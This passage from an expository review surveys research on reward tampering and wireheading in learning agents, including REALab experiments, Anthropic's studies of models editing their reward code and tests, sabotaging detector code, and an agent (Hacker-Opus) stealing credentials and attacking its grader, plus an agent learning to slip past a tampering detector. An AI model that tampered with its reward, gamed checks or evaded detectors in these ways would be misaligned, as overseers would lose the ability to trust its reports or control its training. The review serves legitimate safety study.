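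With only these two models, one accident that refuted μdist would end the agent's caution. The full model class should also include a hypothesis that the agent will receive zero reward forever if it covers the lens itself. The accident wouldn't refute that hypothesis, since the agent didn't cause it.

This is the idea behind the paper's main safety theorem. Suppose an event has never happened, and w is the starting weight of the model in which it leads to zero reward forever. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is then at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, 1 − β must be less than one in a hundred million to keep this bound below 1 percent. An agent that is 95 percent pessimistic gets no guarantee in this case. The paper suggests letting a human mentor act first, so that the true environment and its close variants gain weight before the agent takes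 over.

The mentor is also the agent's main source of new behavior, since pessimism discourages exploration. When the mentor could do much better according to a randomly drawn model, the agent may let the mentor choose the action. The paper proves that the agent's performance eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion as one way to avoid their conclusion, but they have concerns about it. One difficulty is that the pessimistic agent can be computed in practice only with very simple model classes. They hope that practical approximations will preserve its guarantees, but a small ensemble might not. If μdist has a weight of 0.1, an ensemble of five models drawn at random will omit it 59 percent of the time. An agent that picks the policy with the best worst case among those five models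 would then see no risk in tampering. They also describe their argument about wireheading as informal and unsettled.

### Inference in trained networks

Most learning agents today are neural networks, which don't store a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. Training adjusts the network until its behavior earns high reward. If several goals fit the training data equally well, properties of the network and the training method determine which one it pursues.

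Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still jump over obstacles, but they used that skill to pursue a goal that had only coincided with the intended one during training. This is called goal misgeneralization.

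The CoinRun agents behaved as if they kept a single hypothesis. They did not check whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end of the level. But the experiment was unlikely to show such a check, because the coin had been at the end of every training level and testing the difference had never earned any reward. Both goals also concern the game world, so the result is about ambiguity in general rather than the reward signal.

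*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) came closer to the step that Cohen and colleagues' argument needs. In some of its tasks, several features predicted reward perfectly during training but no longer coincided afterwards. In others, the agent had to learn to run experiments to find each episode's causal structure. Deep reinforcement learning agents did poorly in both settings, but improved substantially when they also learned to predict explanations in ordinary language. This kind of training therefore doesn't automatically produce an ability to experiment, although a richer training signal can help.

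In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which only a few levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. They proved that an agent can come close to the best average score and still pursue the substitute, since it loses so little on those few levels. In their grid experiments, training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score was more robust, though it didn't always find the best policy. An agent in ordinary training could likewise miss a rare opportunity to tamper, and concentrating on the largest shortfalls might lead the agent to notice it if those shortfalls are measured in the reward the agent receives.

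Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that, on small classification problems, the probability that ordinary training produces a particular function closely tracks that function's Bayesian posterior probability. If the same were true of an agent's beliefs about reward, each training run would in effect draw one explanation of reward from the posterior, and the agent would keep it until someone retrained it. In the example, one run in ten would produce an agent that tampers at the first opportunity and the other nine would produce agents that never test, so none would behave like the exact planner.

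Meta-training comes closer to exact inference. A network with memory trains on many related tasks and has to work out which one it is facing. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues found in 2020 that networks trained this way behave almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents on simple prediction and gambling tasks. The mix of training tasks acts as the prior. If covering the lens earns reward in one training task out of ten, the policy with the highest average reward is the exact planner's, including the threshold of 36 steps. But if no training task includes a lens to cover, the network has no prior for that choice, and we can't infer from the 2020 result what it would do.

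### Whether dropped hypotheses cost competence

Cohen argues that a very capable agent is unlikely to dismiss the proximal hypothesis without evidence, because an agent that did so would probably also dismiss many other hypotheses that people find reasonable. He compares this to dogmatism, which makes people worse at understanding the world in general. If he is right, the approximations that prevent intervention are found mostly in weaker agents, and developers will remove them as they improve their systems.

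The argument is vulnerable because, in this example, the exact planner's advantage comes entirely from tampering. With 1,000 steps left, it expects about 819 points, while the agent that considers only μdist expects 800, and the 19-point difference is all reward from tampering. The two agents score the same on any task where nobody can tamper, so a developer who compares them on such tasks has no reason to prefer the exact planner. An agent can also drop one hypothesis about reward without being dogmatic about chemistry or engineering.

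*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a formal version of this separation. Its agent has one set of beliefs about which rewards it will observe and another about which states of the world are truly valuable. It may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to, both sets of beliefs give each reward the same probability. For example, a chess program that doesn't yet know which positions win might consider rewards of 1, 0 and −1 equally likely to be deserved. If it rewires its sensor, it can be almost certain of observing a 1, but the probability that the position deserves a 1 is still only one in three by its own estimate. Because the two probabilities differ, the rule forbids the action, even though the agent understands what rewiring the sensor would do.

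The two sets of beliefs are not enough by themselves, because the paper shows that without the restriction on actions, its agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. The paper also considers only a single decision and leaves open how to specify the beliefs about value so that they match the predicted rewards when nobody has tampered.

Cohen's claim is stronger for agents that must learn what earns reward in each new task, like the one that plays unfamiliar video games. Such an agent needs to consider strange hypotheses about reward, and a rule that excluded the proximal ones would have to distinguish them from the others. Designers might write such a rule, but an approximation chosen to save computation would exclude the proximal hypotheses only by accident.

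## Whether model-free learners can acquire tampering they never experienced

An agent that plans with a model can predict that covering the lens would increase its reward, even if it has never covered it. A model-free learner adjusts its behavior according to the rewards it has already received, without explicit hypotheses about where they come from. If it can learn only behaviors it has tried, designers could prevent tampering by making sure it never happens during training.

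### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, train a network with parameters θ to output a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ for each action $a$ after a history $h$. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, use a standard form of the update. After each action $a_t$, training moves the parameters a small step in the direction

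$$(g_t-v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the return that followed the action, and $v_\theta(h_t)$ is the network's estimate of the expected return at that point. The gradient is the direction that makes $a_t$ more probable. The update therefore makes an action more likely if its return was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

The formula includes only the action the agent took. Suppose an agent can work for a reward of 0.8 or cover the lens for a reward of 1, and has always chosen to work. The reward of 1 has never been part of any $g_t$, so it has had no effect on the parameters.

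A learner that stores its policy in a table, with a separate preference for each action in each situation, can't find out that tampering increases its reward without tampering. If the step size is α, taking one action changes the preference for an untried action $b$ in the same situation by $-\alpha(g_t-v)\pi(b)$. The preference for covering the lens can therefore rise when work goes badly, but it rises by the same amount whether covering the lens would earn a reward of 1 or 0. The same limit applies to table-based Q-learning, where the estimate for an action doesn't change until the agent takes that action.

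Once the agent has tried covering the lens, the habit grows faster the more often the agent repeats it. With a step size of 0.1 and an expected return of 0.8, each time the agent covers the lens, the odds that it will do so again rise by about 4 percent. An agent that starts out covering the lens once in a thousand steps needs about 25,000 steps to reach the point where it does so half the time. An agent that starts out doing so once in a million steps needs about 25 million.

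A neural network differs from a table because the same parameters determine its behavior in many situations. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of some other action $b$ after a different history $h'$ is approximately

$$\alpha\,(g_t-v_\theta(h_t))\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b\mid h')$$

In a table, the dot product is zero whenever the two situations differ. In a network, it is positive if the parameter changes that favor $a_t$ also favor $b$. An agent rewarded for falsifying a checklist could then become more likely to falsify its own reward, which it has never done, if the network represents both as editing a file that determines its score.

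A neural learner could come to tamper by four routes:

- Chance exploration: the agent tampers by accident, and the reward reinforces it.
- Generalization: training rewards milder gaming, and the change in parameters carries over to tampering.
- Pretraining: the network has already learned from text what reward is and how an agent might tamper with it.
- Learned planning: the network has learned to search through future actions, and its search reaches a tampering action it has never taken.

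Chance exploration is the only one of the four that is also open to a table-based learner.

### Accidents in REALab

In most simulated environments, tampering cannot happen even by accident, because the reward travels through a channel the agent cannot touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without this protection. The agent collects apples in a 3D room and reads its reward from the distance, along one axis, between two blocks on the floor. If it pushes or carries a block, it changes the reward it observes. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading from then on.

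The platform implements a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step the agent may submit a query $K_t$, for instance the action it has just taken. The designer's feedback function produces true feedback $D_{t+1}=\delta(S_t,K_t)$ from the query and the current state $S_t$. The agent receives only $\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1})$, where the corruption function $c$ depends on the next state, which the agent's action helped bring about. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which $c$ leaves the feedback unchanged. Kumar and colleagues evaluate agents on the true reward, which the agents never observe.

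In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents in a REALab room with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
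| Trained on reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Trained on approval of the action it takes (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Trained on approval of a separately drawn action (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with the secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, but it still disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. Such accidents are frequent enough for training to reinforce them. The standard agent's 78 percent rate is therefore not evidence that an agent can learn tampering it has never tried, since the standard agent had many chances to try it during its 24 hours of training.

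The last two rows of the table show how much depends on which action gets the credit. Both agents learn from an overseer's approval and ignore later consequences. The first submits the action it is taking, so if that action moves a block, the corrupted number reinforces it. The second draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from the feedback on the other, $k$. Suppose moving a block adds an amount $c$ to whatever feedback arrives. The expected update is then

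$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one. The agent therefore doesn't learn to knock over the blocks, however often it does so. The proof holds only if the corruption adds the same amount for every query, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering don't meet this condition. They also simulated the overseer with a network trained on secure rewards.

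The agent with the detector shows that trial and error can refine tampering once it has begun. The detector had caught a previously trained tampering agent in 98 percent of its episodes. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

Whether an agent ever tampers by accident depends on its task and on how much training it has had. Kumar and colleagues point out that accidents are more likely when the task requires the agent to handle parts of the feedback mechanism, and when one action can set off a long sequence of smaller ones. To see the effect of training, suppose tampering takes three particular moves and there are five possible actions at each step. An untrained agent that acts at random has a 1 in 125 chance of making those moves on a given attempt. After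 training, the agent might pick its favorite action 99 percent of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other four. If none of the three moves is its favorite, the chance falls to 1 in 64 million.

### Planning learned inside a network

Planning could help an agent reach an action that is too unlikely to happen by chance, and a model-free learner can learn to plan. Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no model of the game and no search procedure, but its layers ran three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of unfamiliar levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait up to ten steps before its first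 move, it solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels, as one would expect if it used the time to search.

Behavior like this could also come from a large collection of learned rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the activations of a network of the same type. For each square of the board, they trained a small linear classifier to predict from these activations whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than classifiers given only the board. Together, their outputs formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could make the agent form and carry out a different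 plan by altering the activations.

Two other studies of such networks fit this account. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking time began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced the plans to individual channels of the network, whose activity directly represents the tendency of a box or the player to move in a particular direction.

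A network like this can find a sequence of moves it has never made, but the plans that Bush and colleagues decoded lead to target squares. If someone added a switch that raised the reward by 100, a search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets would not be directed toward it, even if it were two steps away. The network also estimates its future return, but it learned those estimates on boards without a switch. Learned planning therefore lets the agent take actions it has never tried, but past reinforcement still determines what it plans for. Planning would lead to tampering only if the network had also learned to aim at reward itself.

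### The dispute over reward as a goal

Turner, who had earlier proved the power-seeking results, argued in 2022 that reward shapes the goals of agents trained this way but is not itself what they optimize for. On his account, if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and moving the gripper towards it. If none of those computations concerns reward, there is no reward-seeking for the press to strengthen.

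Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. He accepts that AIXI is one, but doubts that trained agents become more like AIXI as they improve. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy generally require the agent to keep trying every action, and he notes that an agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that, because training selects for reward, it must produce reward optimizers. If a robot gets reward only when trash reaches the can, training selects just as strongly for getting trash into the can.

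The 2022 argument covered model-free policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the argument's scope, records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that search with a learned model of reward, like those in the earlier sections, because the quantity they maximize when choosing an action includes reward. A policy network's output, by contrast, need not depend on any prediction of reward.

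In reply, Cohen returns to the agent that plays fifty rounds of each unfamiliar video game and has to infer from the early rewards what the game rewards. He considers this deliberate reward optimization, whatever it is called. He grants that a chess program can do without it, but says an agent needs it to perform well across many settings. Once the agent had found that this strategy worked in new games, he argues, it would at least consider using it elsewhere, and would find that it worked there too.

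His critics accept that such an agent can hypothesize that tampering would increase its reward, but dispute that it would act on this hypothesis. One compares the agent to a monk who knows that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. Likewise, an agent might pursue a high score because it has come to value winning games, and have no interest in getting a high number by covering the lens.

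Cohen answers that the deeper motive is irrelevant. We can predict what will happen to a fugitive who tries to enter the White House even if we don't know why he wants to get in, and we can likewise analyze an agent that pursues reward for any reason. This argument works if the agent keeps pursuing reward when reward and winning diverge. The monk is a counterexample to that assumption, and success at ordinary games can't show whether it holds, because in those games reward and winning always coincide.

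The step about unfamiliar games also requires the network to receive reward as an input and remember it, because it has to use reward as evidence during the fifty rounds. Many learners don't meet this condition. The network that Guez and colleagues trained chooses its actions from the history of observations alone. Reward changes its parameters during training, but once training stops, a different reward would have no effect on its behavior unless the change was visible on the board. REALab's agents do receive the reading from the blocks as part of their observations. Cohen's argument is much stronger for such learners, provided their training includes games in which they must discover how to score.

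Turner's claim that a thoughtful agent would refuse to tamper also has a weakness. He conceded that a robot that bumped the button early in training would learn to press it again, and proposed keeping the button out of reach until the robot could foresee the effect of pressing it. He argued that a robot that wants trash put away would then avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead. This requires the robot to understand its own training and protect its present goals from it. The robot must also refuse almost every time. In the earlier example, a learner that covers the lens once in a thousand steps would cover it half the time after about 25,000 steps, whatever its original reasons for working.

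Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, has pointed out that such an agent would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its goals. It would then intervene in the reward process without seeking reward, and might keep putting trash away. So Cohen and colleagues' prediction that an agent would seize its reward signal could come true for a reason they don't give.

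The two sides also disagree about what human behavior shows. Most people don't spend their lives maximizing the brain's reward signals, and Turner takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning tends to produce other values. Cohen replies that people have many innate drives that they didn't learn from reward, so their behavior says little about an agent trained by reward alone. A defender of Turner's view objected that the view already allows for hard-coded reward circuits and for learning by prediction. Neither side has an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

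In 2025 Turner gave up his argument that training can't strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward because an agent early in training has no concept of it. A robot that starts with random parameters has no such concept, but a language model has been trained on text about reward, reward hacking and misbehaving AI before its reinforcement learning begins. It could already connect its situation with reward, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that connection. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that, across varied tasks, chooses reward over task completion more than 70 percent of the time and tries to get reward by influencing the reward signal.

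### From flattery to editing the reward

Language models made it possible to test directly whether generalization or pretraining can lead a model to tamper with its reward when it has never experienced tampering. Researchers often use "reward hacking" for both reward gaming and reward intervention, so what an experiment shows depends on whether the model gamed its reward or intervened in it.

Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the first direct test in 2024, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. At first, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it had access to a mock copy of the code that computed its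 own reward.

The model rewrote the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those cases it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered in 100,000 trials, whereas the first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases. Training the first model to stop flattering users reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and mixing harmlessness training into the series did not prevent it.

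No update had reinforced editing the reward code, so the tampering must have come from the rest of the training together with what the model already knew. A table-based learner could not have produced this result. Turner cites a lower count, 8 in about 33,000, and thinks the experiment supports his view, because the model almost always left an obviously exploitable reward function alone. Both readings are sound, since the experiment is good evidence that tampering can generalize from milder gaming but no evidence that the model had adopted reward as its main goal.

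Even a rate this low would matter if the developers kept training in the environment where tampering increases reward. At 0.14 percent, a run of 5,000 episodes would almost certainly include at least one case of tampering. Generalization would need to produce only that first case, because the updates would reinforce tampering directly from then on.

### Documents about reward hacking

Denison and colleagues' model had practiced gaming. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work that Anthropic published in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to hack its reward just by reading about reward hacking. They used a language model to write two large sets of documents. One described a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often hacks its reward, and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set contained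 a demonstration of a hack, and both mentioned reward hacking and machine learning about equally often. Any difference between models trained on the two sets should therefore come from what the documents claimed about Claude.

Hu and colleagues further trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cut corners. They also looked for reasoning about reward in the notes the models wrote before answering. In a separate test, Haiku, a smaller model, solved programming problems and could see the code that would grade its answer. The code's comments described a flaw that let an answer replace the test function with one that always reported success.

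| Measure | No added documents | "Claude hacks" documents | "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Attempts to replace the test function, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The first four rows mostly concern gaming, such as writing an exaggerated product review. Some criteria were loose enough that an honest answer could meet them. The reasoning is also hard to interpret, because a model that writes about getting a high reward might want reward, but it might equally be using the word loosely or repeating how its documents described Claude.

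The last row is more relevant, since an answer that replaces the test function changes the process that produces the score. Before this test, Haiku had gone through a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers, so no update had reinforced tampering or any milder form of gaming. Only the model trained on the "Claude hacks" documents succeeded, in 0.03 percent of cases. Comments in the grading code pointed out the flaw, which made it easy to find. Even so, the model tampered without having practiced anything like it. With a 0.03 percent success rate, training it with rewards on 10,000 such problems would have had about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success to reinforce.

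More realistic training afterwards reduced attempts to replace the test function to zero or to a level statistically indistinguishable from it, although small increases in subtler kinds of hacking sometimes remained. The tendency may persist undetected, however. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after helpfulness training and trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had earlier been trained on the "Claude hacks" documents became substantially more likely to seek reward.

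The two sets of text were unrealistically large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens (pieces of words). The effect was also inconsistent across models. In one of the larger models, the "Claude hacks" documents did not increase hacking, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why.

### Hacking learned in realistic training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to those methods. One method was to make the program exit early with a code that the grading software treated as success. As expected, the model learned to cheat, because its knowledge made the first attempts likely and reward then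 reinforced them.

When cheating became common, the model also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When asked to do safety research tasks, including work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. A weaker detector would make it easier to cheat undetected, so this comes close to acting on the reward process, though less directly than editing a reward function. The model also showed general hostility unrelated to reward, such as cooperating with malicious users, so the sabotage may have been part of that hostility rather than a plan to get more reward.

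How far the cheating generalized depended on how the training prompt described it. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its broader misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent, even though the rewarded actions were nearly the same. This fits the expression for how one update affects other actions, in which the effect depends on how the network represents the rewarded action. The network apparently represents permitted cheating as less similar to sabotage than unpermitted cheating is.

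*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic researchers trained to hack its rewards. They then placed it in simulated versions of a security incident reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus attacked its package manager, stole credentials, used Hugging Face to look for the answer key, and tried to take over the program that graded it. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked anyway, after confirming that the target appeared to be real. A checkpoint of the same model without the reward-hacking training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

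Given that comparison, reward hacking in training is the likely cause, and the attempt on the grader is plainly reward intervention. The result doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because the prediction excludes systems that developers deliberately train to pursue reward. The researchers conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents.

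According to the software company MindStudio, Anthropic found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to increase its reward beyond the current task. A model that seeks reward only within its current task could still take control of a grader to pass a test. But unlike the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument, it would have no reason to defend the grader after the episode ends.

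## Learners that tamper more than the optimal policy would

An agent can also tamper when tampering brings less reward than doing the task. Suppose an agent has five actions available at each step. One of them presses a button that gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode, while making ten correct moves in a row gives a reward of 1. An ideal planner that knows both options never presses the button. An untrained learner that acts at random has a one in five chance of pressing it at each step, but completes the ten moves only about once in ten million attempts. Training therefore reinforces pressing the button long before it reinforces doing the task, and as the learner presses the button more often, it becomes even less likely to complete the ten moves.

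An agent can tamper often in this case only if its return is far below the best attainable. Let L be how much less the best tampering plan earns than the best honest one, which is 0.7 here. By the same reasoning as the earlier shortfall bound, an agent with a shortfall of ε in a deterministic environment tampers with probability at most ε/L. An agent with a shortfall of 0.07 therefore presses the button at most 10 percent of the time, while one with a shortfall of 0.7 might press it every time.

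### A reward with a fixed ceiling

Metoyer (2026) tested whether capping reward protects it from tampering in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using PPO in two small grid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success in either task earns a reward of up to 1, and faster success earns more.

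The agent also has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 in every episode, grows by a fixed amount per step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's drive D is the sum of the squares of its needs, and it earns a second reward whenever its drive falls:

$$r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}),\qquad D(h)=h_{\text{explore}}^2+h_{\text{grasp}}^2+h_{\text{open}}^2$$

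One of the seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Using it in those runs is reward intervention, because it changes nothing in the game except the numbers used to compute the reward.

The starting drive is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and no policy can collect more relief than that in an episode. When the rewards are added up, every intermediate value of D appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting drive minus the final drive remains. With a discount factor γ, the plus sign comes one step later than the minus sign, so it counts slightly less. If $D_k$ is the drive at step k, the total over an episode of T steps is

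$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k r_k=D_0-\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{k-1}-\gamma^{k}\big)D_k-\gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

None of the subtracted amounts can be negative, so discounting never lifts the total above 0.75.

The agent cannot get around the limit by pressing repeatedly. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, then forty steps after a reset each need is at 0.25 and the drive is at about 0.19. The agent loses about 0.19 in reward as the needs grow, and the next press only restores that amount.

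An episode in which the agent doesn't solve the task therefore earns at most 0.75. Metoyer compared this with plans that do solve it, on 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best plans earned at least 1.46 on every layout. They pressed reset once at the start, and sometimes again just before the goal, and then solved the task. Metoyer considered only tampering plans of this form, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that more presses would be worse. But an exact calculation on a smaller grid with two of the three needs gave similar counts. The optimal policy there pressed once when needs grew by 1/160 per step, which improved its return by only 0.012, and twice when they grew by 1/40, which improved it by only 0.048.

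Metoyer worked out this theory after the experiments, except for the small-grid calculation. The timing matters little for the proof, which anyone can check. The comparison of plans covers a sample of layouts and assumes that the agent sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area.

### What the trained agents did

The agents learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with it and 20 of 20 without it. The DoorKey runs varied how fast the needs grew and whether training used advantage normalization, which rescales each small batch of updates by the typical gap between actual and predicted returns.

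| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Share of steps spent pressing reset | Discounted relief collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.694 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9.6% | 0.710 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 27.0% | 0.722 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18.9% | 0.701 |

The agents with the reset action picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. They collected more than 90 percent of the possible relief and almost none of the task reward, so their total return was less than half that of the best plans.

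### Pursuit of the signal or failure to learn

The agents' behavior was close to random, which suggests that these figures don't reflect agents abandoning the task for easy relief. Entropy, a standard measure of randomness, is 1.946 for a policy that picks all seven actions equally often, and the DoorKey agents with the reset action had median values between 1.84 and 1.94. A random policy presses reset on 14.3 percent of steps, and the trained agents pressed it less often at the slower growth rate.

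Metoyer did not measure how much relief a random policy collects, but a rough calculation gives a minimum. If the agent presses with probability 1/7 at each step and nothing else relieves its needs, its discounted relief is about 0.69 at a growth rate of 1/160. The trained agents collected 0.694 and 0.710, so training added almost nothing. At a growth rate of 1/40, the minimum is about 0.55, and the trained agents collected 0.70 or more while pressing more often than chance. The signal probably shaped their behavior at this rate, although part of the difference could come from relief that the calculation leaves out.

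The training logs also suggest that most agents failed to learn the task. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Two of those runs went on to solve the task. Of the other 77, only 7 showed partial learning followed by a decline. Metoyer had predicted more such declines, and now describes the result as a failure to learn the task, with the rate of pressing adjusting to the growth of the needs. That is a weaker claim than saying the agent wireheads, meaning that it prefers its signal to its task.

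Part of the explanation may be that the reset action removes useful guidance. Without a reset, the agent earns about 0.25 for picking up the key early in an episode. If the agent pressed reset seven steps before, its need to pick things up has regrown to only 0.04, and the key earns about 0.002. Other runs suggest that these rewards for the key and the door made the needs helpful.

Lost guidance can't be the whole explanation. With normalization on, agents without needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards for pressing set the scale in each normalized batch, so the rare reward for reaching the goal has little effect, but did not test this. The PPO used here also included a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which favors a random policy when every action seems about equally good. Nobody has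 checked whether the failure persists without that bonus.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each press, with needs growing by 1/160 per step and normalization on. The agents solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. On the small grid, the optimal policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer had predicted that PPO would continue to tamper at 0.1 and solve the task in about 3 of 20 runs. The actual result was more reassuring, since a penalty that made tampering unprofitable also stopped it from displacing the task.

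Applying the penalty was easy here because the software recorded every press. In the REALab experiments described earlier, when the penalty depended on a detector, the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the last four rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 9 of which were not supported. The only evidence of when the predictions were fixed is Metoyer's own record. The differences in solve rates are far too large to be due to chance, but they come from two tasks and one learning algorithm with essentially one set of settings.

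### Chasing a reward and losing by it

Some of Metoyer's agents without a reset action fell into a clearer trap. In DoorKey, they repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again because each pickup relieved a need. This is reward gaming, because it uses the scoring rule as written. With normalization on, no agent did it when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, the habit gave agents negative total relief, between −1.54 and −1.27, because their other two needs grew while they handled the key.

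Encountering the better reward early was not enough to keep agents from settling into the habit of picking up the key repeatedly. Metoyer tested whether the habit formed because agents discovered it before they found the goal, by starting them in the goal's room early in training. Afterwards, 10 of 20 still had the habit, compared with 9 of 20 agents trained without these starts. No agents settled into it with normalization off, or in KeyCorridor, where nearly all of them picked up the key repeatedly at first and then stopped.

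In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) looked for a similar trap in the video game Snake. For each seed it eats, the snake earns a reward and grows by one cell, which makes it harder to steer without hitting itself. They added a "drug" that gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u cells. They call behavior addictive if it pursues short-term reward in ways that reduce total reward.

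They derive two conditions for a Q-learning agent on an n × n board, where the snake's starting length is L₀:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma}>n^2-L_0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k}{u}<1$$

The first makes the drug's extra reward larger than all the reward the agent could still get from seeds. The second makes the drug give less reward than seeds per cell of added length. Together, they don't make eating the drug a mistake, because an agent that maximizes reward should eat a drug that is worth more than all the seeds that could ever fit on the board.

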